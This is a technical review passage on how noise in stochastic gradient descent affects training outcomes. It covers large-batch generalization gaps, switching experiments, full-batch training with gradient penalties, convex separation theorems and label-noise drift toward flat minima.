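Runs with growing batches offer more indirect evidence. In *Why Does Adaptive Batching Help LLM Pretraining?*, Fazla, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 100 million, 600 million and 1 billion weights on C4, using the same number of tokens for every batch schedule. With 1 billion weights, the final loss was 2.685 for batches of 64, 2.670 for batches of 2,048, and 2.633 for batches that started at 64 and grew. Growing batches also gave the lowest loss at the two smaller sizes. *Critical Batch Size Revisited* (2025) reports a similar gain from growing batches.

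A noisy start evidently did no large, lasting damage in these runs, but it could have done some. The runs with growing batches took 30% to 70% more steps than those with large batches, which could have made up for a slightly worse path. Fazla and colleagues also raised the step size with the square root of the batch size, so their comparison does not isolate the effect of batch noise.

### Comparing predictions at equal loss

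Two models can have the same loss but make different errors, so Vyas and colleagues also measured function distance, the average total variation distance introduced earlier. They compared models at equal loss because otherwise a model that was only further along in training would count as different.

On CIFAR-5m they trained ResNet-18 for 12,000 steps with a step size of 0.05, and raised the batch size of the noisy run from 32 to 512 after 1,500 steps. On C4 they went from 64 to 512 again, and measured the distance on 32,000 sequences. They compared three kinds of pairs:

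- Two runs with large batches throughout, but different random seeds.
- A run with large batches throughout and a run that had switched to large batches.
- A run with large batches throughout and a run that kept its small batches.

The distance was nearly identical for the first two kinds of pairs and clearly larger for the third. On C4, the result was the same for several switching times, with each line averaged over three pairs of seeds.

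The third comparison is a control. It shows that the distance between two models with the same loss can vary. If it were always about the same, the test could never detect a fork. The run that kept its small batches had the same loss as the large-batch run it was compared with, but its predictions differed more, and the extra distance disappeared when the batch size increased.

The seeds determine both the starting weights and the order of the data. Different starting weights could produce enough variation to hide the effect of noise. In an appendix, Vyas and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-5m test with all runs starting from the same weights, and raised the batch size from 32 to 512 or 1,024. The switched run was again as close to a large-batch run as two large-batch runs were to each other. This is stronger evidence than the main experiment because only the batches differ between the runs.

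#### Forks that this test would miss

Small effects hardly change the average distance. Suppose the probability a model assigns to some answer varies from seed to seed, following a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and early noise shifts its average by 0.3s. The average difference between a switched run and a quiet run is then only about 2% larger than between two quiet runs, which is too small to see in a plot based on three pairs of runs. Averaging the predictions of many runs of each kind and then comparing the two averages would be more sensitive.

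Averaging can also hide large effects on a few inputs. If early noise completely reversed the predictions on one input in a thousand, the average distance would rise by at most 0.001.

The test can miss even a large fork if quiet runs also fork among themselves. Suppose half of all quiet runs reach solution A and half reach solution B, depending on the seed, while runs with a noisy start always reach A. Two quiet runs then reach different solutions half of the time, and so do a quiet run and a formerly noisy run. The average distance is the same for both kinds of pair, even though the noisy start determines the outcome. Comparing formerly noisy runs with each other would expose this fork, because they would always reach the same solution, but Vyas and colleagues do not report that comparison. Starting all runs from the same weights helps if the starting weights determine whether a quiet run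 reaches A or B, but not if the data order does.

The likelihood of such a fork depends on how much runs with different seeds differ in what they learn, which a later section covers. The test does make it unlikely that these networks have a fork where all quiet runs learn roughly the same function and early noise leads to a substantially different one.

Wang and colleagues report losses but not distances between predictions, so their longer runs add only loss evidence, which is the weaker of the two kinds. Li and colleagues also separate performance from behavior in their work on reinforcement learning. They call batch sizes equivalent if the models reach similar scores after similar numbers of samples, but note that the models may have learned different behavior.

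### How close is a batch of 512 to noiseless training?

Even the least noisy runs in these experiments had some noise, so any conclusion about gradient descent is an extrapolation. In the preprint, Vyas and colleagues say that these runs seem to approximate gradient flow closely.

This is reasonable for scatter. In the bowl, the excess loss is proportional to 1/B, so raising the batch size from 64 to 512 removes seven eighths of it, and going from 512 to an infinite batch would remove the last eighth. If scatter were the only effect of noise, the unmeasured part would be one seventh of the difference the experiments measured.

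A fork's effect need not shrink so smoothly. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on pictures of clothing, the threshold lay somewhere between batch sizes of four and 100. Someone who compared only batch sizes of one and four would have seen both runs leave the minimum that gradient descent had found, and concluded that noise makes no difference. Similarly, the tests on C4 can detect a fork if the threshold lies between 64 and 512, but not if it lies above 512.

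*Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2024) provides some evidence on where large batches start to behave like the full data set. In image classifiers trained offline with squared error, the sharpness at which training settles, measured by the top Hessian eigenvalue, rises steeply with batch size up to a critical value and then flattens out near the level of full-batch gradient descent. The critical value depends on the step size. If a batch size of 512 were above it for GPT-2-small, that would support the extrapolation, but Vyas and colleagues did not measure that value.

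The same work raises a problem for the switching test. When the batch size or step size changes during training, the sharpness at which the run later settles depends on its history, so two runs that now have identical settings can differ in sharpness. This doesn't contradict the golden path hypothesis, which does not cover weights. But a switched run that has rejoined the large-batch curve may still be affected by its noisy start, and the loss and function distance might not reveal this.

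### Changing the step size instead

The preprint contains a second set of experiments that Vyas and colleagues left out of the conference version. They kept the batch size fixed and varied the step size. They measured training time as step size times number of steps, so a run with a tenth of the step size got ten times as many steps.

The results resembled those for batch size. With reused data, larger steps eventually led to a lower test loss. With fresh data, smaller steps were better at every point in training time.

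The switching test on C4 used batches of 256 and cut the step size from 0.0006 to 0.00006 after 60% of the training time. The loss dropped and then followed a shifted copy of the small-step curve. The reverse test raised the step size tenfold, gradually over a short period to keep training stable. The loss rose until it matched the curve of a run that had used large steps from the start, with essentially no shift.

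They also measured function distance. On CIFAR-5m, with batches of 128, they cut the step size from 0.05 to 0.005 early in training. At equal loss, this run was as close to a small-step run as two small-step runs with different seeds were to each other. On C4, they described the distances as "comparable", a slightly weaker description than for CIFAR-5m.

These experiments test the preprint's broader claim. Cutting the step size tenfold at a fixed batch size cuts the noise ratio η/B tenfold and also brings the run closer to gradient flow. If the run then behaves as though it had always taken small steps, neither the noise nor the large steps seem to have put it on a different path. A lasting difference would have shown that at least one of them mattered, but not which one.

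Later work on language models gives a reason for caution about what "the same solution" means here. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models with 20 to 150 million weights and then fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a narrower task, such as writing code. Fine-tuning usually makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text. Models first trained with a larger peak step size lost less of this ability for the same gain on code, even when the larger steps had left them with a higher loss before fine-tuning.

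Watts and colleagues found an even clearer difference with sharpness-aware minimization, a method that steers training away from sharp regions of the loss. Among models with the same loss on ordinary text, those trained with this method consistently forgot less during fine-tuning. Fine-tuning moves the weights, so its effect depends on how the loss curves around them, which comparing the original models' predictions does not measure. Watts and colleagues varied the step size and the training method but not the batch size, so their results don't show whether batch noise alone can leave such a hidden difference.

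## When data are reused, does noise lead to a better solution?

In the offline runs of Vyas and colleagues, small batches ended with lower test loss than large batches. Other researchers had reported this pattern years earlier and debated whether noise caused it.

### The large-batch gap

In *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016) compared small and large batches on six networks. The data were handwritten digits (MNIST), speech (TIMIT), and small photographs in ten classes (CIFAR-10) or 100 (CIFAR-100). They trained each network with Adam from five random starting points until the loss stopped improving. Small batches had 256 examples, and large batches had a tenth of the training set (5,000 photographs for CIFAR).

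Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, but test accuracy was lower with large batches than with small ones on all six networks. This difference became known as the generalization gap. Stopping earlier would not have closed it, because test accuracy in the large-batch runs did not peak and then fall.

Keskar and colleagues also measured sharpness. Hessian eigenvalues required too much computation, so the researchers searched for the largest rise in training loss when each weight x changes by at most 0.001(|x| + 1). They divided this rise by one plus the loss and multiplied by 100.

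| Network and data | Test accuracy, batch of 256 | Test accuracy, batch of 10% | Sharpness, batch of 256 | Sharpness, batch of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
| Fully connected, TIMIT | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 29 | 707 |
| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| Shallow convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 30 | 259 |
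| Deep convolutional, CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 13 | 422 |

Their explanation was a helpful fork, where noise pushes small-batch runs out of sharp minima and into flatter ones that generalize better. To test this, they ran an early version of the switching experiment. They trained with batches of 256 for 100 passes, saved the weights after each pass, and continued from each saved point with large batches. Runs continued after only a few small-batch passes ended in sharp minima and were no more accurate than ordinary large-batch runs. Those continued from later points reached flatter minima and were more accurate. The early noise therefore had a lasting effect, but only if it had acted for a while. The latest starting points are weak evidence, though, because a run that already fits its training data hardly moves, whatever the batch size.

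The evidence that sharpness causes the accuracy gap is weaker. On MNIST, the large-batch solutions were over 150 times as sharp as the small-batch ones but only 0.2 percentage points less accurate. When Keskar and colleagues randomly flipped, rotated and shifted the CIFAR photographs during training, the two deep networks were slightly more accurate with large batches than with small ones, but the sharpness of the large-batch solutions was still in the hundreds.

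Some of the difference in sharpness may also reflect larger weights. The small-batch runs ended three to ten times as far from their starting point as the large-batch runs. Because these networks use batch normalization, larger weights need not change the output. They do make a change of 0.001 in a weight matter less.

### More steps and larger steps

A pass through 50,000 photographs takes 195 steps with batches of 256 but ten with batches of 5,000. Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry (2017), in *Train longer, generalize better*, argued that large-batch training generalizes worse because it takes too few steps. They found that early in training, the distance from the starting weights grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. If good flat minima are far from the starting weights, reaching them takes many steps.

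They compared batches of 4,096 and 128 and changed the large-batch settings one at a time. For a ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, test accuracy was 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. The changes had these effects:

- Multiplying the step size by √32, or about 5.7, raised the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%.
- Computing the normalization statistics on blocks of 128 examples instead of the whole batch, called ghost batch normalization, raised it to 90.50%.
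- Training for 32 times as many passes, so that the number of steps was the same as with small batches, raised it to 93.07%.

With all three changes, large batches beat small ones on five of six networks and did 0.13 points worse on the sixth. Hoffer and colleagues concluded that large batches have no inherent generalization problem.

Noise may still matter, because their changes restored it. The random part of each step has covariance η²Σ/B. Multiplying B by 32 and η by √32 leaves this covariance unchanged, which is why Hoffer and colleagues chose the square-root rule. They also tried keeping the step size fixed and multiplying each example's gradient by a random factor with mean one and enough variance to restore the small-batch noise, which worked about equally well. In *Improved generalization by noise enhancement*, Mori and Ueda (2020) later amplified the noise without changing the step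 size or the batch size, and reported that large batches with amplified noise generalized even better than small batches.

### The same number of steps, with the best step size

Christopher Shallue and colleagues raised a related objection in 2018. They argued that much of the apparent benefit of small batches arose because researchers either hadn't tuned the step size for large batches or had trained all batch sizes for the same number of passes through the data, which gave large batches fewer steps.

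Smith and colleagues, who distinguished the noise-dominated and curvature-dominated regimes, designed an experiment to meet both objections. They gave every batch size the same number of steps and searched for the best step size for each. After 9,725 steps on CIFAR-10, a Wide-ResNet reached a test accuracy of 94.9% with batches of 2,048 but only 92.5% with batches of 16,384. The large-batch run generalized worse even though it reached a lower training loss and used eight times as much compute, going through the data about 3,200 times instead of 400. This is good evidence for a helpful fork in offline training, although it concerns accuracy and not the distance between predictions.

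The two regimes also help explain why earlier comparisons disagreed. In another experiment, Smith and colleagues fixed the number of passes through the data at 200. With plain SGD, accuracy was about the same for all batch sizes up to 512, and the best step size grew in proportion to the batch size, so the noise ratio η/B stayed the same. Above 512, the curvature of the loss kept the step size from growing further, so the ratio fell, and accuracy fell with it. A comparison of small and moderately large batches, each with its best step size, can therefore find no gap because both runs are equally noisy.

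They also varied the length of training at a batch size of 64. When they increased the number of passes 128-fold, the step size that gave the lowest training loss fell by a factor of 16, but the one that gave the best test accuracy fell only by a factor of two. They suggest that there is a preferred noise level, which matters mostly early in training. Since the batch size was fixed, the result would also fit a preferred step size.

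### Full-batch training that matches SGD

Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Training Is Not Necessary for Generalization*, removed batch noise entirely. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with the gradient over all 50,000 photographs, and modified the training until it matched a well-tuned SGD run with batches of 128:

| Training | Steps | Accuracy on held-out photographs |
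|---|---|---|
| SGD, batches of 128, peak step size 0.1 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, same settings and number of passes | 300 | 75.42% |
| Longer training, peak step size 0.4 | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping added | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty added, peak step size 0.8 | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Stronger gradient penalty | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Poor optimization caused most of the initial 20-point gap. The first full-batch run ended with a training loss of about 0.52, compared with 0.0017 for SGD, so it had not fitted the data. Training for longer lowered the loss to about 0.035, but the loss kept spiking because the run was at the edge of stability. Clipping the gradient to a maximum length of 0.25 limited the size of each step without changing its direction, and the training loss then matched that of SGD.

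At that point the two networks fitted the training data equally well, but the full-batch network was still 1.85 points less accurate on new photographs. To close this gap, Geiping and colleagues divided the training set into fixed blocks of 128 photographs and penalized the squared length of each block's gradient. According to the formula of Smith, Dherin and colleagues, SGD imposes this penalty implicitly. For the stronger version they used blocks of 32. The larger step size helped only with the penalty. Without the penalty, it lowered accuracy slightly, to 93.75%.

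When Geiping and colleagues added the penalty to ordinary SGD, accuracy rose only to 95.81%, an increase within the variation between runs. If the penalty were just a generally useful regularizer, we would expect it to help SGD more. The result suggests that SGD already had most of the penalty's benefit.

#### Removing the remaining randomness

These runs still had one source of randomness, because the training program randomly cropped and mirrored the photographs. Geiping and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment without cropping or mirroring. Full-batch training with clipping and the stronger penalty reached 89.17%, compared with 84.32% for SGD with its original settings and 90.07% for SGD with twice the step size.

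They also generated ten altered versions of each photograph in advance and trained on this fixed set of 500,000. Full-batch training, with no randomness after the starting weights were chosen, then reached 95.11% in a single run, and SGD reached 95.20%. Without clipping and the penalty, full-batch training reached only 88.44%. So the random alterations had helped by making the data more varied, and drawing new ones during training made little difference.

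#### Does this refute the fork?

The experiment refutes the claim that good generalization requires randomness during training. The penalty also worked on other networks. With it, full-batch training slightly beat SGD on a ResNet-50, a ResNet-152 and a DenseNet-121, and came within about half a point of SGD on a VGG-16.

This result does not refute the fork hypothesis, which compares noisy and noiseless training on the same loss, because the penalized run minimizes a different loss. Without the penalty, full-batch training reached the same training loss as SGD but a worse solution, as the fork hypothesis predicts if noise helps. The most natural reading is that batch noise had been acting as a penalty, and that a deterministic term can have the same effect.

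The penalty may not imitate noise closely. Its strength is proportional to the step size, so at its peak it was eight times as strong as the formula implies for the SGD run, even before the switch to smaller blocks. The formula also assumes much smaller steps than either run used. SGD took 39 times as many steps and did not use clipping, so the missing noise may not account for all of the 1.85 points. Geiping and colleagues compared the networks' accuracies but not their predictions, so the penalized network may have learned the same function as the SGD network or a different one that is equally accurate.

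### When does a run settle on one valley?

Keskar and colleagues' switching experiment suggested that noise has to act for some time before it affects the final solution. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how long in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*.

They trained a small fully connected network on MNIST with SGD. At various points in the run, they copied the weights and continued from the copy with full-batch gradient descent, which settles into the valley the noisy run was in at that point. They then compared the test images that each pair of continued runs got wrong. They measured similarity as the number of images both got wrong divided by the number at least one got wrong. If two networks each misclassify 200 images and 150 of those are the same, the similarity is 150/250, or 0.6.

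Continuations started early in training made clearly different errors from one another. Those started from a certain point on, which Yang and colleagues call the freezing time, all made nearly the same errors. Among continuations started before the freezing time, later ones ended with lower test loss and in flatter regions, with flatness defined by Yang and colleagues as the inverse of the geometric mean of the ten largest Hessian eigenvalues. In most settings, freezing happened no later than when the network first classified every training image correctly.

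They then varied the step size η from 0.002 to 0.1 and the batch size B from 10 to 500, which changed the noise ratio η/B by a factor of up to 2,500. Each setting had 20 runs from the same starting weights. More noise delayed freezing, even when they measured time as step size times number of steps. It also led to flatter final solutions and a wider spread of final weights among the 20 runs.

This is direct evidence that noise affects which solution an offline run reaches. Because the similarity measure compares errors, the solutions differ in more than their weights. The evidence that noise leads to a *better* solution is much weaker. Test accuracy varied little across the grid. The best of the 20 runs was more accurate with more noise, but the best of 20 tends to improve whenever results are more spread out, even if the average stays the same. Flatness is also hard to interpret here because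 it kept increasing during noiseless training. Yang and colleagues attribute this partly to the rescaling of weights between layers, which doesn't change the function.

#### A model with two valleys

To explain these results, Yang and colleagues analyzed a loss with two equally deep valleys, one γ times as flat as the other. As training proceeds, both valleys become flatter and the barrier between them rises. They assume the noise is proportional to the curvature, so it is weaker in the flatter valley, and a run takes longer to leave that valley than the sharper one.

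Surprisingly, at any fixed stage of training, more noise makes the flatter valley *less* likely, because a run can then leave both valleys easily. But more noise also keeps the run moving until a later stage, when the barrier is higher and the preference for the flatter valley is stronger. In their approximation, the second effect wins. The probability of ending in the flatter valley is

1 / (1 + γ^(−1/2) · (√D / c)^(1−γ))

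where D is the noise strength and c is a constant. Suppose γ is 1.5 and the probability is 77% at some noise level. Doubling the noise raises it to about 80%. The effect of a modest change in noise is therefore small in this example, although it adds up over a range as wide as the one in the experiment.

In this model, noise matters even though both valleys are stable for SGD. In the two-example problem of Wu and colleagues, by contrast, SGD leaves one minimum because that minimum is unstable.

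### Theorems for convex losses

The experiments leave open whether SGD can have a provable advantage on new data. Two theorems from 2021 show that it can, even for convex losses, which have no poor local minima for noise to escape from. (A loss is convex if its graph never rises above the straight line between any two of its points.)

In both theorems, the loss on each example is convex with a bounded slope, and the weights must stay within a ball of radius one. The aim is to bring the population loss within ε of its minimum. SGD that uses each of n examples once, with a step size of order 1/√n, brings the population loss within order 1/√n of the minimum, so it needs order 1/ε² examples and as many steps.

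Amir, Koren and Livni (2021), in *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)*, studied gradient descent that takes T steps of size η on a fixed set of n examples. They proved that for some problems its expected population loss exceeds the minimum by at least order

η√T + 1/(ηT)

until this reaches a constant. The second term is large if the weights have not moved far enough. The first is due to overfitting. The best compromise is η = T^(−3/4), which makes both terms equal to T^(−1/4), so getting within ε takes order 1/ε⁴ steps. For ε = 0.1, ignoring constants, that is 10,000 steps instead of 100. With the more usual step size of order ε and order 1/ε² steps, gradient descent gets within ε of the lowest *training* loss, but its population loss can remain a constant amount too high.

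#### How gradient descent overfits here

In the problem that Amir and colleagues constructed, a coin toss decides for each example and each weight whether that example penalizes negative values of that weight. With n examples, the probability that none of them penalizes negative values of a given weight is 2^(−n). If there are enough weights, many of them will have no such penalty in any example.

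A tiny term in the loss first pushes exactly these weights slightly above zero. Another term then pushes them below zero, one per step, by η each. After T steps, their distance from the origin is about η√T. The training loss doesn't penalize this, but the loss on a new example penalizes about half of these weights, which raises the population loss by order η√T.

The construction needs at least T · 2^(n+5) weights, where n is the number of examples and T is the number of steps. With 100 examples and 10,000 steps, that is about 4 × 10³⁵ weights. If the number of examples is instead on the order of the number of weights divided by ε², any method that gets close to the lowest training loss also gets close to the lowest population loss, so SGD loses its advantage. Amir and colleagues left open what happens in much of the range between these two cases.

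#### More than noise

In *Never Go Full Batch (in Stochastic Convex Optimization)* (2021), Amir, Carmon and colleagues extended the result to all methods that use only the exact loss and gradient over the fixed examples. To get within ε of the minimum, such a method needs either order 1/ε⁴ steps or a number of examples that grows with the number of weights. SGD gets within order 1/√n of the minimum in order n steps, while these methods take order n² steps. Each of their steps requires the gradients of all n examples, so they compute order n³ gradients in total.

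The theorem covers momentum, changing step sizes, and any regularization or random noise added to the gradient that is chosen independently of the data. So randomness alone does not give SGD its advantage in these problems. SGD also uses the gradients of individual examples, while the other methods use only their average.

The neural network experiments offer a suggestive parallel to the theorems. Hoffer and colleagues replaced batch noise by multiplying the gradients of individual examples, and Geiping and colleagues used a penalty based on the gradients of separate blocks. Both methods use information that the average gradient does not contain. But when Geiping and colleagues added simple noise to the gradient in their 300-step run, accuracy fell from 75.42% to 61.41%. The theorems don't apply directly to these experiments, because they concern the hardest convex problems and networks are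 not convex.

More importantly, the theorems compare methods that differ in two ways. SGD is noisy and uses each example once, while full-batch descent is noiseless and uses the same examples at every step. If gradient descent could use the exact gradient of the population loss, the standard bound for convex losses, η + 1/(ηT), would apply directly to the population loss, and order 1/ε² steps of size ε would be enough. Noiseless training with fresh data would therefore be as fast as SGD, up to constants. The separation comes from reusing the data, so it is compatible with a golden path in online training.

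The theorems also don't cover the usual offline case, in which SGD passes over the same examples many times, because the guarantee for SGD depends on fresh examples. So they can't explain the large-batch gap by themselves.

### How long do reused data act like fresh data?

To isolate the effect of reuse, one has to keep the noise the same and change only the data. Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020) did this with image classifiers in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, using CIFAR-5m, a dataset they created for the purpose. They trained each network twice with the same batch size, step sizes and number of steps, once with 100 passes over 50,000 images and once with a single pass over 5 million.

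They compared the networks' soft error, which is one minus the probability that a network assigns to the correct class. They stopped both runs when the offline one reached a training error of 1% or finished its 100 passes. Until then, the two runs had similar soft errors on test pictures, for a range of standard networks and for step sizes from 0.001 to 0.1. For 500 randomly generated convolutional networks, the two errors were often within 3% of each other. Results were similar for photographs of dogs and birds, although there the "fresh" data consisted of up to eight passes over 155,000 photographs.

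An offline run therefore performs almost like an online one until it has nearly fitted its training set. In the runs of Vyas and colleagues, the advantage of small batches also appeared late, but the noise may have acted earlier. Yang and colleagues found that the valley a run ends up in is determined before or around the time the run fits its training set, and the effect on test loss may become visible only afterwards.

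Nakkiran and colleagues infer that networks which learn quickly online also generalize well offline. Convolutional networks, for instance, beat fully connected ones in both settings. At an equal number of steps, large batches do better online but eventually worse offline. This does not contradict the inference, because the comparison between the two settings ends when the training error reaches 1%, and large batches can fall behind after that.

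The exception does narrow down how noise could be helping. The test loss of an offline run equals the test loss of the matching online run plus the extra loss from reusing data. At any given step, large batches have the lower online loss, at least in the experiments of Vyas and colleagues. If their offline loss is still higher, reuse must add more to their loss than it adds for small batches, by more than their online advantage. The whole benefit of small batches in those experiments therefore came from limiting the extra loss from reuse. A slower fit to the training set could produce some of this benefit without any fork. But slower fitting can't explain why large batches also had the higher early-stopping loss on C4, or why they did worse in Smith and colleagues' runs even with the best step size.

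## How can noise move training among equally good minima?

In the two-example problem of Wu and colleagues, noise makes SGD jump from one minimum to another. Noise can also move training more slowly when the minima form a valley. A noiseless run stops at the first point of the valley floor it reaches, because the gradient is zero there. A noisy run keeps jittering from side to side, and the jitter can carry it along the floor in a consistent direction.

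### Two weights and a noisy label

The network that multiplies its input by u and then by v is simple enough to work out this drift in full. Suppose the input is always 1, and the label y is 1 plus a random error with mean zero and variance σ², with a new error at every step. The loss is ½(uv − y)². If r = uv − y is the residual, one step of SGD gives

u' = u − ηrv and v' = v − ηru

Squaring both equations and subtracting one from the other cancels the terms in ηr and leaves

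u'² − v'² = (1 − η²r²)(u² − v²)

Gradient flow keeps the imbalance u² − v² constant. SGD multiplies it by 1 − η²r² at every step, and this is exact, not an approximation for small steps. Starting from (2, 0.1), with a step size of 0.1 where there is one, the results are:

| Training | Imbalance | Endpoint | Hessian trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient flow | Stays at 3.99 | (2.06, 0.49) | 4.46 |
| Gradient descent without label noise | Falls to 3.95 | (2.05, 0.49) | 4.43 |
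| SGD with label noise of variance 1 | Falls by about 1% per step | Close to (1, 1) | About 2 |

Gradient descent loses only about 1% of the imbalance in total. Its residual starts at −0.8 and nearly vanishes within a dozen steps, and after that the factor is 1. With label noise the residual never vanishes, because no choice of weights can predict the error in the next label. The imbalance halves roughly every 60 steps and is about 0.1 after 300. Since uv keeps fluctuating around 1, both weights end up near 1, the flattest point of the valley.

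A larger batch slows the drift. The average of B independent label errors has variance σ²/B, so near the valley floor the imbalance shrinks by a fraction of about η²σ²/B per step. With batches of ten, halving the imbalance takes about 600 steps instead of 60. If training time is measured as step size times number of steps, the rate is (η/B)σ², which depends on the same noise ratio as the scatter.

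If the labels contain no errors, the drift ends as soon as the network fits them, whatever the batch size.

Every point with uv = 1 computes the same function, so this fork is only in the weights. Neither of Vyas and colleagues' tests would detect it. If a run near (1, 1) switches to noiseless training, its jitter dies away, and its loss and predictions match those of a run that was noiseless from the start. The Hessian trace is still 2 for the run that switched and about 4.5 for the run that was always noiseless.

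### Why the drift has a direction

The label errors cause a steady drift along the valley, even though they have mean zero, because of the shape of the walls. At a small distance δ from the floor, the loss is about ½(u² + v²)δ². On either side of the floor, the gradient mostly pulls the run back, and these pulls cancel on average. But the pull also has a small component along the valley, toward smaller u² + v². This component points the same way on both sides, so it adds up from step to step.

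For small steps, the variance of δ is about ησ²/(2B) everywhere on the floor, because the noise and the restoring pull both grow with u² + v². The jitter therefore raises the average loss by about

(ησ²/4B)(u² + v²)

which is smallest where the valley is flattest. SGD behaves as if the level floor had a gentle slope.

*Degeneracies are sticky for SGD* shows the same zigzag in simulations of another loss with two weights. That loss has a line of minima leading to an especially flat point. SGD slid along the line to this point, even though the exact gradient is zero everywhere on the line. In a variant where the loss has no curvature anywhere on the line, the batch noise vanished there too, and runs got stuck where they first reached the line. So the drift needs at least one steep direction in which the run can jitter.

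### The modified loss

A similar penalty exists for other networks, in the modified loss that Smith and colleagues derived. It is η/4 times the mean squared length of a batch's gradient. The mean squared length of a random vector is the squared length of its mean plus its total variance, so the penalty equals

(η/4)‖∇L(w)‖² + (η/4B) tr Σ(w)

if the training set is much larger than a batch. Here tr Σ is the trace of the covariance of the gradients from single examples.

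At a minimum the exact gradient is zero, so only the term with tr Σ can remain. Gradient descent lacks that term, so it stays at whatever point of the valley floor it reaches, except that a large step can make the sharpest points unstable. In the two-weight example, a label error ε produces the gradient −ε(v, u) on the valley floor, so tr Σ is σ²(u² + v²). The penalty is then (ησ²/4B)(u² + v²), the same expression obtained from the jitter.

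Smith and colleagues derived the penalty by comparing one pass of SGD through m batches with gradient flow over the same training time. In SGD, each batch's gradient depends on how earlier batches moved the weights. To second order in η, this adds a correction for each pair of an earlier and a later batch. Averaging each order of the batches with its reverse counts all pairs of different batches equally. Gradient flow on the original loss has the same corrections, plus one for each batch paired with itself. SGD lacks these extra corrections because it computes a batch's gradient before that batch moves the weights. Their absence has the same effect as a penalty on the squared length of each batch's gradient.

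Smith and colleagues then tested whether the penalty helps a real network. They trained a Wide-ResNet on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 and constant step sizes. The step size with the best test accuracy, 1/64, was 16 times as large as the one with the best training accuracy. Next, they added the penalty to the loss explicitly, with a coefficient λ in place of η, and trained with a small step size of 1/512. This raised test accuracy, and the best λ was also 1/64. With that penalty in the loss, the same step size gave the best training and test accuracy.

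These results suggest that larger steps helped mainly by strengthening the implicit penalty. They concern the whole penalty, not just the noise term, though the noise term usually dominates when batches are small. The derivation also covers only one pass through the data. Drift along a valley takes much longer than that, so it needs a different kind of proof.

### What the theorems on label noise prove

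Three papers give such proofs for SGD with a new random error added to the label at every step. The proofs cover broad classes of smooth networks, mainly for squared error with a single output.

This setting has counterparts in ordinary training. Blanc, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit regularization for deep neural networks driven by an Ornstein-Uhlenbeck like process*, point out that it is equivalent to ordinary SGD on a data set that contains every input twice, once with a label that is too high and once with a label that is too low by the same amount. No network can fit both copies, so the batch noise persists at the best fit. Contradictory or unpredictable labels in ordinary data have the same effect, so in online training the noise persists even at the lowest possible population loss.

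Blanc and colleagues proved a local result about weights that fit the original labels perfectly. Their regularizer is the squared length of the gradient of the network's output with respect to the weights, averaged over the training inputs. At a perfect fit, it is proportional to the Hessian trace. If the regularizer has a slope along the set of perfect fits, SGD with step size η leaves the neighborhood, moving the weights by order η^0.4 within η^(−1.6) steps, and the regularizer falls by a similar amount. If it has no such slope, SGD stays nearby for at least that long. For a step size of 0.001, ignoring constants, the movement in the first case is about 0.06 within about 63,000 steps. This distance shrinks to zero with the step size, so the theorem does not determine where a run ends up.

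Damian, Ma and Lee (2021), in *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers*, extended the analysis to long runs by joining many local stretches. They proved that a run starting near a perfect fit comes close to a stationary point of L + λR, with

λ = ησ²/B and R = −(1/2η) Σᵢ log(1 − ηλᵢ/2)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the Hessian. For small steps, R is a quarter of the Hessian trace, so λR is once again the penalty from the two-weight example. For larger steps, R penalizes large eigenvalues disproportionately. The two-weight example has this effect too. Jitter across the valley makes the residual larger than the label noise alone would, so the imbalance shrinks by about 1.3% per step at first, where the valley is sharp, and by 1.1% near the end.

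A stationary point is where L + λR has no slope. It need not be the flattest minimum, or even the flattest in its part of the valley, so the paper's title claims somewhat more than this theorem proves. Damian and colleagues also contrast label noise with ordinary batch noise, which cannot move a run away from a perfect fit, even one that generalizes poorly.

Li, Wang and Arora (2021), in *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?*, described motion along the valley in the limit of a small learning rate η. To separate the slow drift from the fast jitter, they tracked the point that gradient flow would reach from the current weights, which the jitter hardly affects. Over on the order of 1/η² steps, the path of this point approaches a definite limit for any noise covariance. With label noise, the limit is a smooth path that reduces the Hessian trace. Other noise can have a component along the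 valley, which adds random motion to the drift.

Ignoring constants, the drift takes 1/η² steps, which is 100 for η = 0.1 but a million for η = 0.001. Jumping over a barrier into another basin takes on the order of e^(1/η) steps. For η = 0.01, that is more than 10⁴³ steps, compared with 10,000 for the drift. As the step size shrinks, jumps therefore become impractical long before drift does.

#### Simpler curves through the same points

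Blanc and colleagues found that drift changed what a network computed. They trained small networks of rectified linear units to fit 12 points in the plane. Without label noise, SGD fitted the points perfectly from five random starts, but the curves between the points differed. With label noise, all ten random starts led to simple curves that mostly joined the points with straight segments.

The simplification came late in training. In one pair of runs, with and without label noise, the training loss was close to zero early on. The length of the curve settled at about 5.2 without label noise but kept falling to about 4.3 with it.

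Blanc and colleagues also proved that if such a network's curve through the points switches between bending upward and bending downward more often than the data require, a small change in the weights can lower the regularizer while preserving the fit. The drift therefore has a way to remove unnecessary wiggles. The proof treats the slope of a unit at its kink as zero.

Label noise had a similar effect when the task was to recover a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 from 2,500 measurements. The training error quickly fell to zero with or without label noise. The error on new measurements stayed large without label noise but fell to zero with it, over a time proportional to 1/η².

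### When noise changes the function

For diagonal linear networks, we can prove that even ordinary batch noise, with correct labels, can change the learned function. Such a network predicts the label as a weighted sum of the input features, but each coefficient is a product of two weights, βⱼ = uⱼvⱼ, so each feature in effect has its own two-weight network.

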